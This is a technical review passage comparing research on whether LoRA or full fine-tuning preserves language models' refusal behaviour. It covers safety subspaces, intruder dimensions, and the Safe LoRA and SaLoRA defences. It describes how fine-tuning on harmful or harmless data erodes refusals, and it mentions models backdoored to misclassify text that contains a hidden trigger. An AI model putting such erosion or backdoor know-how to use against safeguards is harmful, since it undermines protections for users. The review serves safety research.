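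The models didn't need most of those directions to learn to refuse. LoRA at rank 1 on the feed-forward matrices made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did, as judged by Llama Guard 3 on 310 harmful requests. It also kept their accuracy on math, science and coding tests close to the original, while full fine-tuning lowered it. The researchers saved a checkpoint after every pass through the data and compared the best combinations of safety and reasoning that each method reached, so the result doesn't depend on one stopping point.

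They also varied the LoRA settings on the 14-billion-parameter model. Rank 1 gave the best trade-off on a math competition test and close to the best on a science test. Putting adapters on only the feed-forward matrix that expands the layer's input worked about as well as putting them on all three feed-forward matrices. On two tests, training only the middle 16 of the 48 layers worked as well as training all of them, and on two others it was slightly worse. Training only early or late layers did worse.

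The scaling factor may have helped the rank-1 adapter. The researchers report α = 16, which multiplies the update by 16 at rank 1. If they kept the same α at higher ranks, the multipliers there were smaller, and the comparison shows that one direction is enough when its update can be large.

LoRA's advantage also didn't extend to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Safety training with LoRA did not give it a good trade-off between safety and usefulness. The researchers suggest that following instructions is a simpler ability than reasoning and uses fewer directions, so a low-rank update is more likely to damage it.

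### Safety updates and the original weights

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* reports better results for LoRA on ordinary chat models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 4,000 prompts written to trick a model into complying, each paired with a safe answer. For Llama, the success rate of such prompts on one test fell from 18.3% to 0.45% with LoRA and to 0.05% with full fine-tuning. Llama's MMLU score fell from 54.5% to 53.5% with LoRA and to 9.3% with full fine-tuning. The researchers note that the fully fine-tuned models often refused harmless requests.

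They attribute LoRA's advantage to the angle between the update and the original weights. For each weight matrix, they found the eight strongest input directions of the original matrix and of the update, then computed the cosine of the angle between every direction in one set and every direction in the other. A cosine near 0 means two directions are almost at right angles, and one near 1 means they almost coincide. They took the largest cosine for each matrix and looked at the five matrices where it was highest. These five values were typically below 0.1 with LoRA and generally above 0.4 with full fine-tuning.

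The researchers conclude that LoRA puts safety into a subspace that is nearly orthogonal to the one the model already uses, which keeps the two from interfering. However, a random update would give similar values. Two random directions in a space of 4096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016. If the researchers measured all seven attention and feed-forward matrices in each of Llama's 32 layers, they computed

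32 × 7 × 8 × 8 = 14,336

cosines, and the largest of that many chance values would be about four times the typical size, or 0.06. LoRA's matrix A starts with random entries, and its rows determine the update's input directions. Much of the orthogonality could therefore come from LoRA's starting point and have little to do with safety.

Two other measurements suggest that the training data also matter. LoRA adapters trained on 4,000 finance examples and 4,000 coding examples overlapped more with the original weights than the safety adapter did. The researchers also compared activations before and after safety training. LoRA changed activations less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts and more on jailbreak prompts. A well-targeted safety update would have this effect, and the comparison doesn't depend on singular vectors.

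Rank had only a slight effect on these adapters, but general ability dropped somewhat more at very small ranks. This differs from the finding that rank 1 was best for reasoning models. When the researchers varied the rank from 4 to 20, the number of clearly nonzero singular values in the update always equaled the rank, so the adapters used every available direction even though a few might have been enough.

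### New directions in LoRA updates

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* also reports directions unlike the original ones, called intruder dimensions, but links them to forgetting. To count them, the researchers compared the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix after fine-tuning with all of its singular vectors from before. A vector counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity with every one of the original vectors is below a chosen threshold.

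Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruders, even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, and mostly made small adjustments to directions that were already strong. LoRA models based on Llama-2-7B, trained on code or math, had intruders at ranks up to at least 256. At rank 2048, a LoRA model trained on math had none and resembled the fully fine-tuned model. Four LoRA variants, including PiSSA, also produced intruders.

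The singular values of the intruder dimensions rose during training, along with the model's accuracy on the new task. The number of these dimensions rose with the size of the training set, then leveled off. The learning rate and α also affected how many appeared, but the random seed did not.

The researchers then reduced the singular values of the intruders in finished models. The models became much better at predicting text like their original training data and lost only a little accuracy on the new task. Doing the same to other singular vectors didn't have this effect. The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changes only the intruders.

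These findings are compatible with the near-orthogonality of the safety adapters, but they weaken the idea that orthogonal updates can't interfere. A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 4096 singular vectors on each side, and together they span the whole space. No new direction can be at right angles to all of them. An intruder can have a small cosine with each one, for example 1/64, because the squared cosines still add up to

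4096 × (1/64)² = 1

Such a direction overlaps slightly with many of the matrix's existing directions. It is at right angles to the eight strongest, but it can still overlap with the other 4088, and refusals could depend on any of them.

A small experiment with the reasoning models supports this caution. The researchers removed from a LoRA safety update every part that overlapped with the 64 strongest input and output directions of the original weights. The model's safety score fell, and they had to scale up the rest to recover it. Unless the score fell only because the update was smaller, at least some of what the adapter had learned about refusing was in directions that the original model used heavily.

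*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* measured forgetting by testing models on common-sense and science questions and on how well they predicted earlier training text, but it did not test harmful requests. If intruder dimensions also weaken refusals, shrinking them should restore some safety. A researcher could check this on any LoRA model that refuses fewer harmful requests after training on harmless data.

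### What rank-1 refusal training implies for harmless data

If a rank-1 adapter can install refusal by changing one direction per matrix, it may also be able to disturb refusal that way. This doesn't establish that it will do so when a user trains it on harmless data. Every example in the refusal experiments rewarded the model for refusing, which pushed training toward the right direction, whereas summaries or math problems don't reward the model for changing how it refuses.

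Neither of the two refusal-training papers tests safety erosion on harmless data. The researchers who trained the chat models did use LoRA to fine-tune an aligned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless finance and coding data. They report these adapters' general ability and overlap with the original weights, but no harmful-response rate.

The way LoRA learns suggests how harmless data might still affect refusals. When a training step changes a row of A, it adds a combination of the inputs the layer received from the training examples. An adapter trained on harmless instructions therefore learns to respond to features of those instructions. Some of these, such as the phrasing of a request, also occur in harmful prompts. If the adapter's response to them pushes the model toward answering, it may do so for harmful requests as well. None of the experiments described here measured this.

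The researchers behind the reasoning-model experiments also analyzed a simplified linear model in which a network already has one skill and learns another. LoRA first uses its rank to learn the new skill. Any spare rank then erases the strongest directions of the old skill, because these respond to noise in the new inputs. The share of the old skill that the model loses is at most about

(spare rank) / (stable rank of the old skill)

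In their application, the old skill is reasoning, which probably uses many directions, and the new skill is refusing. If the old skill has a stable rank of 118.5, one of the values they simulated, each spare direction reduces that skill by at most about 0.8%.

Harmless fine-tuning of an aligned model reverses these roles. Refusing is now the old skill, and if it depends on roughly one direction, a single spare direction could erase nearly all of it. In the simulation where the old skill had a stable rank of 1.2, no choice of rank let the network do well on both skills. The analysis uses a linear model, which is far simpler than a chat model, and assumes that the two skills use orthogonal inputs. Still, the theory that supports using LoRA to add refusals gives little reason to expect that LoRA will preserve them.

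### Is there a separate safety subspace?

A safety subspace is more useful for protecting refusals if it carries little besides safety, because otherwise keeping updates out of it would also stop the model from learning. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether safety subspaces meet this condition in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used full fine-tuning throughout, so their results apply only indirectly to LoRA.

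To find a candidate subspace, they subtracted the weights of the developer's base model (before it had learned to act as a chat assistant) from the aligned model's weights and took the strongest directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 math problems or 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers. If the subspace were specific to safety, it should contain a larger share of the weight change from the harmful data than from the math data.

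The share of an update's squared size that lay inside the subspace rose in proportion to the number of directions included, and rose equally for math and harmful updates. Random subspaces of the same size contained just as large a share.

The candidate directions did have more influence on behavior than random ones. Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of each update that lay inside the subspace, discarded the rest, and tested the resulting models on school math and on harmful requests. GPT-4o-mini gave the harmfulness scores. For Llama-2 7B, the score rose from 1.74 to 3.41 with the whole harmful update. With only the part in the strongest quarter of the directions, it rose to 2.34, so that part produced

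(2.34 − 1.74) / (3.41 − 1.74) = 36%

of the increase. The table applies this calculation to all five models. The comparison is with a quarter of the directions picked at random from the same alignment update.

| Model | Math gain, strongest quarter | Math gain, random quarter | Rise in harmfulness, strongest quarter | Rise in harmfulness, random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
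| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the strongest directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, so they reflect the model's general sensitivity to change. The results for the two smallest models fit this conclusion. In the three larger models, the strongest directions had a clearer advantage for harmfulness than for math. The math percentages are rough, since the paper rounds accuracy to two decimals and Qwen2.5 7B improved by only 7 points. But the Llama-2 results suggest that a subspace can matter more for safety than for other abilities without being specific to safety.

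They also trained on math data with 20% harmful examples, then tried to remove the harm by deleting the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together, and deleting the candidate directions lowered math accuracy more than deleting random ones. MMLU accuracy stayed steady in the two models they checked, so general damage doesn't explain the result.

In the comparison most relevant to harmless data, Ponkshe and colleagues measured how far the main directions of different updates overlap, on a scale from 0 (all at right angles) to 1 (identical). All pairs overlapped more than chance would predict. The math and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update. The researchers then made their own versions of the models by training the base models on safe answers only, and in these the math and safety updates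 overlapped most.

If learning math changes many of the same directions as learning to be safe, harmless training could disturb refusals. This fits Li and Kim's finding that harmless fine-tuning reuses safety units for other purposes. However, an overlap measure can't show whether one update reverses another, because an update and its exact opposite span the same subspace.

The models that Ponkshe and colleagues trained for safety were not very safe. The Llama-2 version had a harmfulness score of 3.54, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's chat version. An update that improves safety so little may not be a good guide to where safety is located in the model. They also don't report a harmfulness score for the models trained only on math, which would have shown whether the overlap accompanied a loss of safety.

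In their last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues gave the models 5,000 math prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful sets, then compared the main directions of the activations in the later layers. The directions for the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those for the math prompts. The researchers take this as evidence that the model has no distinct subspace for harmful content.

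A model may still be able to tell harmful and harmless prompts apart when their activation subspaces overlap. For example, if all harmless prompts produce activations near +1 along some direction and all harmful ones produce activations near −1, both groups lie on the same line and their subspaces overlap completely, but a cutoff at zero separates them. Linear probes like those in *SaLoRA* test for this kind of separation, and Li and colleagues found that the activations for normal and malicious requests diverge in the middle layers.

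Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a direction in a particular model's activations can control refusal, but they dispute that such directions form a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives further training.

### Loss on harmful text before and after fine-tuning

Bach and colleagues looked for signs of preserved safety in a model's loss, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. They compared each aligned model with LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions of it. They calculated the loss on each example in a dataset before and after fine-tuning, then the correlation between the two sets of losses. A correlation of 1 means that fine-tuning kept the examples' losses in the same order with the same relative spacing.

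The measurements include the 330 HEx-PHI prompts and five harmless sets covering general instructions, code, medicine and reading. The last column repeats the harmful-response rates on AdvBench.

| Model | Method | Loss correlation, harmful | Loss correlation, harmless sets | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | LoRA | 0.992 | −0.47 to 0.60 | 21.4% |
| Llama-2 7B | Full | 0.852 | 0.00 to 0.65 | 52.0% |
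| Llama-3.1 8B | LoRA | 0.995 | 0.51 to 0.78 | 25.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Full | 0.990 | 0.37 to 0.75 | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | LoRA | 0.994 | 0.01 to 0.86 | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Full | 0.941 | 0.01 to 0.53 | Not reported |

The correlation on harmful content was high for both methods and slightly higher for LoRA in all three models. It was lower and much more variable on the harmless sets. Bach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning leaves the model's safety behavior largely intact but moves it to less influential regions. The success of their repair method, which builds on this idea, is some evidence for it.

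The correlation between losses before and after fine-tuning is of little use for judging whether a model refuses. It would be 1 even if every harmful text became much more probable, for example if losses of 6, 8 and 10 fell to 3, 5 and 7. Losses on harmful text did fall in all three model families, including from 11.35 to 10.10 in Llama-2. The Llama-3.1 model with LoRA had a correlation of 0.995 and still answered a quarter of the AdvBench prompts harmfully. With full fine-tuning, the correlation was only 0.005 lower, but the harmful-response rate was 16.5 points higher. The only clearly lower correlation, 0.852, was for the Llama-2 model whose accuracy on science questions fell to chance after full fine-tuning.

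It is also unclear what text these losses were computed on. Bach and colleagues call HEx-PHI a set of harmful instructions and don't say whether they added answers. If they used only the instructions, the loss measures how well the model predicts the wording of a request and doesn't directly measure refusal. The loss on the harmful set is also strangely high. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave each one the same probability would have an average loss of ln 32,000, or about 10.4. The original Llama-2 model averaged about 3 on ordinary instructions but 11.35 on the harmful set, which is worse than uniform guessing. Perhaps the loss covered only a few very improbable tokens, in which case the high correlations could reflect how the examples were formatted.

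In a second analysis, Bach and colleagues looked at how the loss changes when the weights move a little. They shifted the weights of Llama-3 8B by small amounts along two directions, recorded the loss at each point of a 20 × 20 grid, and calculated how sharply the surface curves at each point. They then compared the curvature before and after fine-tuning:

structural difference = (1 − |correlation of the two curvatures|) × 100%

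In one set of plots, the difference is 1.46% for harmful prompts and 20.37% for general instructions. The paper doesn't name the fine-tuning method used for these plots, but it appears to be full fine-tuning, since LoRA is presented separately. For LoRA, the differences are 12.79% for harmful prompts and 71.98% for general instructions. Under both methods, the plotted shape changed less for harmful content than for general content.

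By this measure, LoRA changed the loss surface for harmful content about nine times as much as the other method did, the opposite of what the loss correlations suggest. But the percentages are probably not comparable. The original model should be the same in both sets of plots, yet its loss ranges from roughly 6 to 20 in one and from 10 to 25 in the other, so the two analyses probably shifted the weights along different directions. Each grid also used only 32 examples. A fair comparison would measure the LoRA model and the fully fine-tuned model along the same directions, with the same examples, after both had learned the task equally well.

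## Tests of LoRA variants built to keep safety behavior

LoRA limits how many directions an update can use in each weight matrix, but training determines which ones. Some variants also restrict which directions are available, to keep the update from disturbing refusals. Two of these, Safe LoRA and SaLoRA, have been tested on harmless data and retested at least once by other researchers. Both train about as many parameters as ordinary LoRA. If either is much safer than ordinary LoRA after learning the task equally well, then ordinary LoRA's small parameter count was not enough to protect the model.

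### How Safe LoRA changes an update

Safe LoRA repairs an adapter after ordinary LoRA training has finished. It uses no safety data and no further training, but it does need the model's weights from before and after the developer aligned it. For Llama-2, these are the public base model and the chat model. The procedure treats each matrix that has an adapter separately:

1. Subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones: V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.
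2. Build a projection matrix from V: Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Multiplying an update by Ĉ is supposed to keep only the part that lies in the output directions V uses.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the update and its projected version, ⟨ΔW, ĈΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ · ‖ĈΔW‖), where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with ĈΔW. Otherwise, leave the update alone.

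A low similarity means that the update points away from the changes the developer made during alignment, which *Safe LoRA* proposes is the root cause of safety erosion. Those changes cover more than safety, though, because the same training taught the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

The formula for Ĉ has a problem. The query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B are square, so the inverse of VᵀV exists only if V itself has an inverse. In that case

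V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I

and the projection leaves every update exactly as it was. The experiments used a faster substitute:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

If V has singular values σᵢ and output directions uᵢ, then C multiplies the part of the update along uᵢ by σᵢ²/‖V‖, whereas a projection would either keep or delete each direction. These multipliers add up to ‖V‖, so in a matrix with 4096 output directions they average ‖V‖/4096. If ‖V‖ were 10, the average would be about 0.002. Replacing ΔW with CΔW could therefore delete most of the update as well as change its direction. The cosine similarity in step 3 wouldn't reveal this because it ignores size.

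One of the paper's own tests fits this reading. After training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the researchers applied C to every adapter. The repaired model scored 1.055 for harmfulness and 6.34 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, compared with 1.058 and 6.31 for the original model. The repair seems to have returned the model almost exactly to its starting point.

### Safe LoRA on harmless data

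The researchers tested Safe LoRA on two harmless datasets, Alpaca and a set of 1,000 conversations paired with summaries. They applied rank-8 adapters to the query and value matrices. In the table, the task score is MT-Bench (from 1 to 10) for Alpaca and ROUGE-1 (word overlap with a reference summary) for the conversations. The last column gives the share of answers to harmful prompts that contained no refusal phrase.

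| Model and data | Version | Task score | Harmfulness score | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | Original | 6.31 | 1.06 | 3.0% |
| | LoRA | 5.06 | 2.25 | 86.7% |
| | Safe LoRA | 5.62 | 1.09 | 6.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, summaries | Original | 34.0% | 1.06 | 3.0% |
| | LoRA | 49.6% | 1.27 | 9.7% |
| | Safe LoRA | 51.0% | 1.06 | 3.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, summaries | Original | 28.7% | 1.10 | 6.4% |
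| | LoRA | 49.0% | 1.16 | 7.3% |
| | Safe LoRA | 47.6% | 1.15 | 7.0% |

On Alpaca, Safe LoRA removed nearly all of the harm that LoRA had caused, but it's less clear how much of the fine-tuning survived. LoRA lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.31 to 5.06. Safe LoRA raised it again, but so would a method that simply undid the training. In a side comparison of Ĉ and C, the paper reports a harmfulness score of 1.05 and an MT-Bench score of 6.35 for the Alpaca model repaired with C, nearly the same as the original model's scores. The paper doesn't explain why these differ from the 1.09 and 5.62 in its main results.

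The summaries are better evidence, because the original model was poor at them and ROUGE-1 can show whether the model kept what it had learned. For Llama-2, the threshold of 0.35 selected only seven of the 64 matrices with adapters. Repairing those seven cut the share of answers without a refusal phrase from 9.7% (32 of 330) to 3.9% (13 of 330), a drop of about three standard errors, and the summaries got no worse. The seven updates apparently contributed a large part of the harm and little of the new skill.

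That result is some evidence of where the harm was, but weaker evidence of its direction. Since C shrinks updates, deleting the seven updates might have worked just as well. One control that deleted them and another that repaired seven random matrices would show whether the projection itself matters.

For Llama-3, LoRA fine-tuning on the summaries caused almost no safety erosion (24 answers without a refusal phrase, up from 21), so Safe LoRA had almost nothing to fix. It lowered ROUGE-1 by 1.4 points, which may be noise in a test of 200 summaries. The drop can be larger when there is more safety loss to repair. With 100 harmful examples mixed into the summaries, Safe LoRA lowered a Gemma model's ROUGE-1 score from 49.95% to 46.49%.

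The paper also compares Safe LoRA with SafeInstr, which adds harmful requests paired with safe answers to the training data. SafeInstr barely helped on Alpaca, with a harmfulness score of 2.04 against LoRA's 2.25. But the researchers set the number of safety examples at a tenth of their 100 harmful examples, so there were only ten among about 50,000 training examples. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a reasonable amount of safety data would work.

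### How SaLoRA restricts training

SaLoRA acts during training. Before fine-tuning starts, the researchers run about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers through the original model and use the results to build a fixed matrix, called the safety module, for each layer that gets an adapter.

Let X_h hold the inputs that a layer receives on this safety data, so that WX_h holds its outputs. A singular value decomposition of WX_h gives the output directions the layer uses most on these texts. SaLoRA takes the strongest 32 and puts them in the columns of a matrix U. The safety module is

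C = I − UUᵀ

Multiplying a vector by C removes its part along those 32 directions and keeps the rest. If an output had only two entries and the protected direction were the first, C would turn (3, 5) into (0, 5). C is a true projection, unlike Safe LoRA's substitute.

The module sits after the adapter, so everything the adapter adds to the output has to pass through it. If A₀ and B₀ are the adapter's starting values, the full update is

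ΔW = C(BA − B₀A₀)

SaLoRA's update is zero when training starts, and it adds nothing along the 32 protected directions whatever values A and B take. In a 4096-dimensional layer, it can still change the output along the other 4,064 directions for any input, including a harmful prompt. The update is the difference of two rank-r products, so its rank can be as high as 2r. It can therefore span more directions than an ordinary LoRA update with the same number of trained parameters.

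The starting values matter because the module makes training harder. SaLoRA builds B₀ and A₀ from the strongest components of the original weight matrix instead of starting B at zero. It uses a sample of the fine-tuning data to keep the part of B₀ that lies in the output directions most active on the task. *SaLoRA* reports that without this step, the method learned commonsense reasoning less well than ordinary LoRA.

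The paper supports its design with a proof that training on harmless data will disturb the weights that respond to harmful prompts, provided those weights also respond to harmless ones. The proof uses the gradient of the whole update ΔW, before LoRA splits it into A and B. Rank doesn't appear in it, so the same argument applies to full fine-tuning. The proof gives only a lower bound on the overlap between the gradient and the safety weights. That bound is zero if any token in the training text has no effect on the loss, so the proof doesn't show that the disturbance is large.

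### SaLoRA beside LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA

The SaLoRA paper tested SaLoRA in the same Alpaca experiment as ordinary LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA. The paper used 70% of AdvBench to build the safety module and the other 30% to test every method. The table gives harmful-response rates at rank 16 and includes the paper's own test of Safe LoRA.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 |
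|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 47.8% |
| LoRA | 23.7% | 15.7% | 11.7% | 82.5% |
| DoRA | 23.7% | 18.8% | 10.1% | 64.5% |
| PiSSA | 31.7% | 17.4% | 13.8% | 83.3% |
| Safe LoRA | 15.7% | 10.1% | 8.5% | 63.0% |
| SaLoRA | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 31.7% |

SaLoRA had the lowest rate for every model. It also had the lowest rates at rank 32, with 1.4% to 4.4% for the three Llama models and 36.5% for Mistral. With about 140 test prompts, the 20-point gap between LoRA and SaLoRA on Llama-2-7B is about five standard errors, and the 9-point gap on Llama-3.1 is nearly three.

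At rank 32, LoRA, PiSSA and SaLoRA each train 16.8 million parameters on Llama-2-7B, but their harmful-response rates were 31.7%, 35.7% and 4.4%, so parameter count can't explain the differences. PiSSA starts its adapter at the main components of the original weights, much as SaLoRA does, but has no safety module. Its harmful-response rate was slightly higher than LoRA's, which suggests that the module, rather than the initialization, made SaLoRA safer.

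On the 15,000 commonsense examples, SaLoRA was both safer and more accurate than LoRA at every rank (accuracy is averaged over eight question sets), so differences in learning don't explain the gap either.

| Rank | LoRA: accuracy | SaLoRA: accuracy | LoRA: harmful | SaLoRA: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 59.2% | 62.9% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 60.5% | 62.3% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 62.8% | 65.7% | 8.5% | 0.7% |

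Much of SaLoRA's accuracy gain over LoRA comes from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, where SaLoRA scored 17 to 23 points higher. Without HellaSwag, the two methods are about equal at rank 32, and SaLoRA is 0.7 to 1.9 points ahead at the other ranks. The comparison is still one of the better controlled results on harmless data, because the safer model learned at least as much as the LoRA model.

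SaLoRA used 300 harmful prompts that LoRA did not, and they came from AdvBench, the same collection as the test prompts. If AdvBench prompts resemble one another, a module built from most of them could work better on the rest than on requests from other sources. Testing Llama-2 on prompts from another benchmark would have checked this. The paper includes an attack that appends a long string of optimized text to the prompts, and SaLoRA kept Llama-3.1 about as safe as the original under it, but those requests also came from AdvBench. Ordinary LoRA with the same 300 examples added to its training data would also have been a fairer comparison.

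It is also unclear what the 32 directions represent. The method picks the directions that a layer uses most on harmful prompts and refusals, without checking whether the layer uses them just as much on ordinary text. Some may be general-purpose directions, which would fit other researchers' doubts that a separate safety subspace exists. Deleting 32 random directions would remove less than 1% of a typical update and probably change nothing, so the chosen ones must matter in some way. Building the module from 300 harmless prompts instead would show whether their effect is specific to safety.

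Mistral gave harmful answers to 47.8% of the prompts before fine-tuning and 31.7% after fine-tuning with SaLoRA. This drop is odd for a method meant to preserve behavior. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning weakened other features and so made the safety features relatively stronger, but they don't test this.

### Safe LoRA in other researchers' hands

In the *SaLoRA* experiments, Safe LoRA lowered every model's harmful-response rate, but by much less than in the Safe LoRA paper. At rank 16, Llama-2-7B's rate fell from 23.7% to 15.7%. Adding a sentence to the prompt that reminded the model to be a responsible assistant lowered the same LoRA model's rate to 11.7%, but did little for Mistral. The researchers used the 0.35 threshold that the Safe LoRA paper had used for conversation summaries. That threshold may have been a poor choice, because their learning rate was four times as high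 and their data were different. They were also proposing a competing method, and they don't report the Safe LoRA models' task performance.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* provides a more independent test of Safe LoRA. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that the original tests of Safe LoRA and SaLoRA differed in target modules, ranks, learning rates, harmful prompts and judges. They applied Safe LoRA to their own LoRA checkpoints, using code adapted from the official version. For each model and dataset, they compared the most accurate LoRA checkpoint with the most accurate Safe LoRA one. Each cell below gives the change in accuracy, then the change in the harmful-response rate, both in percentage points.

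| Model | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −3.1, −4.0 | −8.0, −2.5 | −1.0, −5.9 | −0.8, 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7, −3.8 | −4.1, +3.1 | 0.0, −1.3 | −0.1, +2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | +6.3, −1.5 | +1.5, −5.8 | −1.0, −43.0 | −0.1, 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.8, −1.2 | −1.8, +4.0 | +0.8, −17.1 | −0.4, +1.1 |

For the Llama models, Safe LoRA reduced harm in five of the eight cases and never improved accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's harm rate on Science10k rose from 3.6% to 6.7%. With 1,840 test prompts, that rise is about four standard errors, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it.

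For the Qwen models, harm also fell in five of eight cases, but accuracy rose in four. The two largest drops in harm, both on ARC, mostly reflect the judge's difficulty scoring one-letter answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Safe LoRA made answers more coherent after training on ARC and BoolQ. It is useful for models to regain the ability to write full answers, but that doesn't mean they have regained their refusals.

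The researchers also picked the least harmful Safe LoRA checkpoint in each case. For the Llama models, this checkpoint was always safer but less accurate than the LoRA checkpoint. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-response rate on GSM8K fell from 6.9% to 2.5%, but its accuracy dropped from 68.5% to 49.7%, not far above the 45.9% it had before fine-tuning. This is consistent with Safe LoRA mostly undoing the fine-tuning. The comparison also favors Safe LoRA, because it compares the safest of 20 Safe LoRA checkpoints with a LoRA checkpoint chosen for accuracy alone. The safest of the 20 LoRA checkpoints might have been nearly as good.

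Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, used Safe LoRA to try to clean models that an attacker had trained to misclassify text containing a hidden trigger. They repaired about half of the adapters' matrices. On a news-sorting task, accuracy on text without the trigger fell from 90.5% to 83.5% for a 1B Llama model, from 91.5% to 86.5% for a 3B one and from 90% to 58% for a 4B Qwen model. On a simpler task, judging whether a review was positive, accuracy changed by at most 2.5 points. Because these models had been attacked, the figures don't carry over directly to harmless fine-tuning, but they suggest that the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the model and the task.

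### A test in which LoRA made a model refuse more

Li and colleagues also retested SaLoRA on harmless data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct for one pass over 5,000 Alpaca examples, once with ordinary LoRA and once with SaLoRA, using the main settings from each method's original paper. They sent each fine-tuned model 100 harmful requests and counted the answers that contained a refusal phrase.

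| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 100% | 99% | 99% |

Ordinary LoRA raised Llama's refusal rate by 13 points, almost three standard errors, and left Qwen's practically unchanged, so by this measure there was no safety erosion for SaLoRA to prevent. SaLoRA's extra 4 points on Llama amount to four more refusals out of 100, which could easily be chance.

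This contradicts any claim that LoRA on harmless data always erodes safety. So do the LoRA runs by Vishnubhotla and colleagues that became less harmful. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that LoRA *can* erode safety. In the *SaLoRA* experiments, the safety of Llama-3.1-8B clearly eroded after one pass over the full Alpaca set, which has about ten times as many examples. Dataset size can't fully explain the difference, because Guo and colleagues saw an even larger rise in harm for the same model with 5,000 Alpaca examples. They made five passes over the data and used a language model as the judge.

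The way Li and colleagues counted refusals may matter most. They searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", but in sample answers from Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Llama models decline with "I can't" before fine-tuning. If the search missed that wording, it would have undercounted the original model's refusals, and fine-tuning could then have raised the count just by changing how the model phrased them. The starting refusal rate of 82% looks low, given that Springer and colleagues' judge gave the same model an average harmfulness score of only 1.11.

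Li and colleagues warn that matching phrases can't show whether a refusal was effective and recommend also reporting a judge's verdict, but their SaLoRA test reports only the refusal rate. The test also includes no harmless requests, so it can't show whether the Llama model became more cautious about everything.

SaLoRA gave only limited protection when the same researchers mixed harmful examples into the data. With 250 harmful question-and-answer pairs among 5,000 examples, Llama's refusal rate was 4% after LoRA and 16% after SaLoRA. Qwen's was 6% after LoRA and 12% after SaLoRA. The safety module blocked the adapter from writing along the 32 protected directions in each layer, but the models still learned to comply, so there must be other routes to compliance. Harmless data probably just pushes the model toward them less strongly.

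### Restricting full fine-tuning in the same way

Nothing in either method depends on low rank. Safe LoRA can repair any update, and SaLoRA's module could filter a full-size one. Combining them with full fine-tuning would help to separate the effect of a small parameter count from the effect of a restricted direction, but only *Safe LoRA* has tried this, and only on harmful data. The researchers fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, then multiplied the change in each matrix by C:

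W = W_before + C(W_after − W_before)

| Method | Harmfulness score | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.06 | 6.31 |
| LoRA | 4.66 | 4.54 |
| Full fine-tuning | 4.71 | 4.33 |
| LoRA, repaired | 1.06 | 6.34 |
| Full fine-tuning, repaired | 1.05 | 6.40 |

The repair worked equally well on both models, but it left them so close to the original that it may have erased the effects of the training. Because the training data contained no useful task, the experiment can't show whether the repair preserves useful learning. Vishnubhotla et al. and Li et al. retested these defenses only on LoRA adapters, and *SaLoRA* includes no full fine-tuning results.

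A test on harmless data would compare LoRA and full fine-tuning, each with and without the restriction, at equal task accuracy. SaLoRA's module suits this test well because it blocks only 32 output directions per matrix and leaves the other 99% of a full update free. If full fine-tuning with the module preserved refusals as well as SaLoRA does, low rank would have contributed nothing to safety. If it still eroded safety more than SaLoRA, low rank would explain part of SaLoRA's advantage.

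Li and Kim partly succeeded in preserving safety behavior by freezing safety units, which suggests that restricting fine-tuning can help even without a low rank. After repair with Bach and colleagues' method, though, fully fine-tuned models were more harmful than LoRA models, perhaps because full fine-tuning had moved them further from the original weights.

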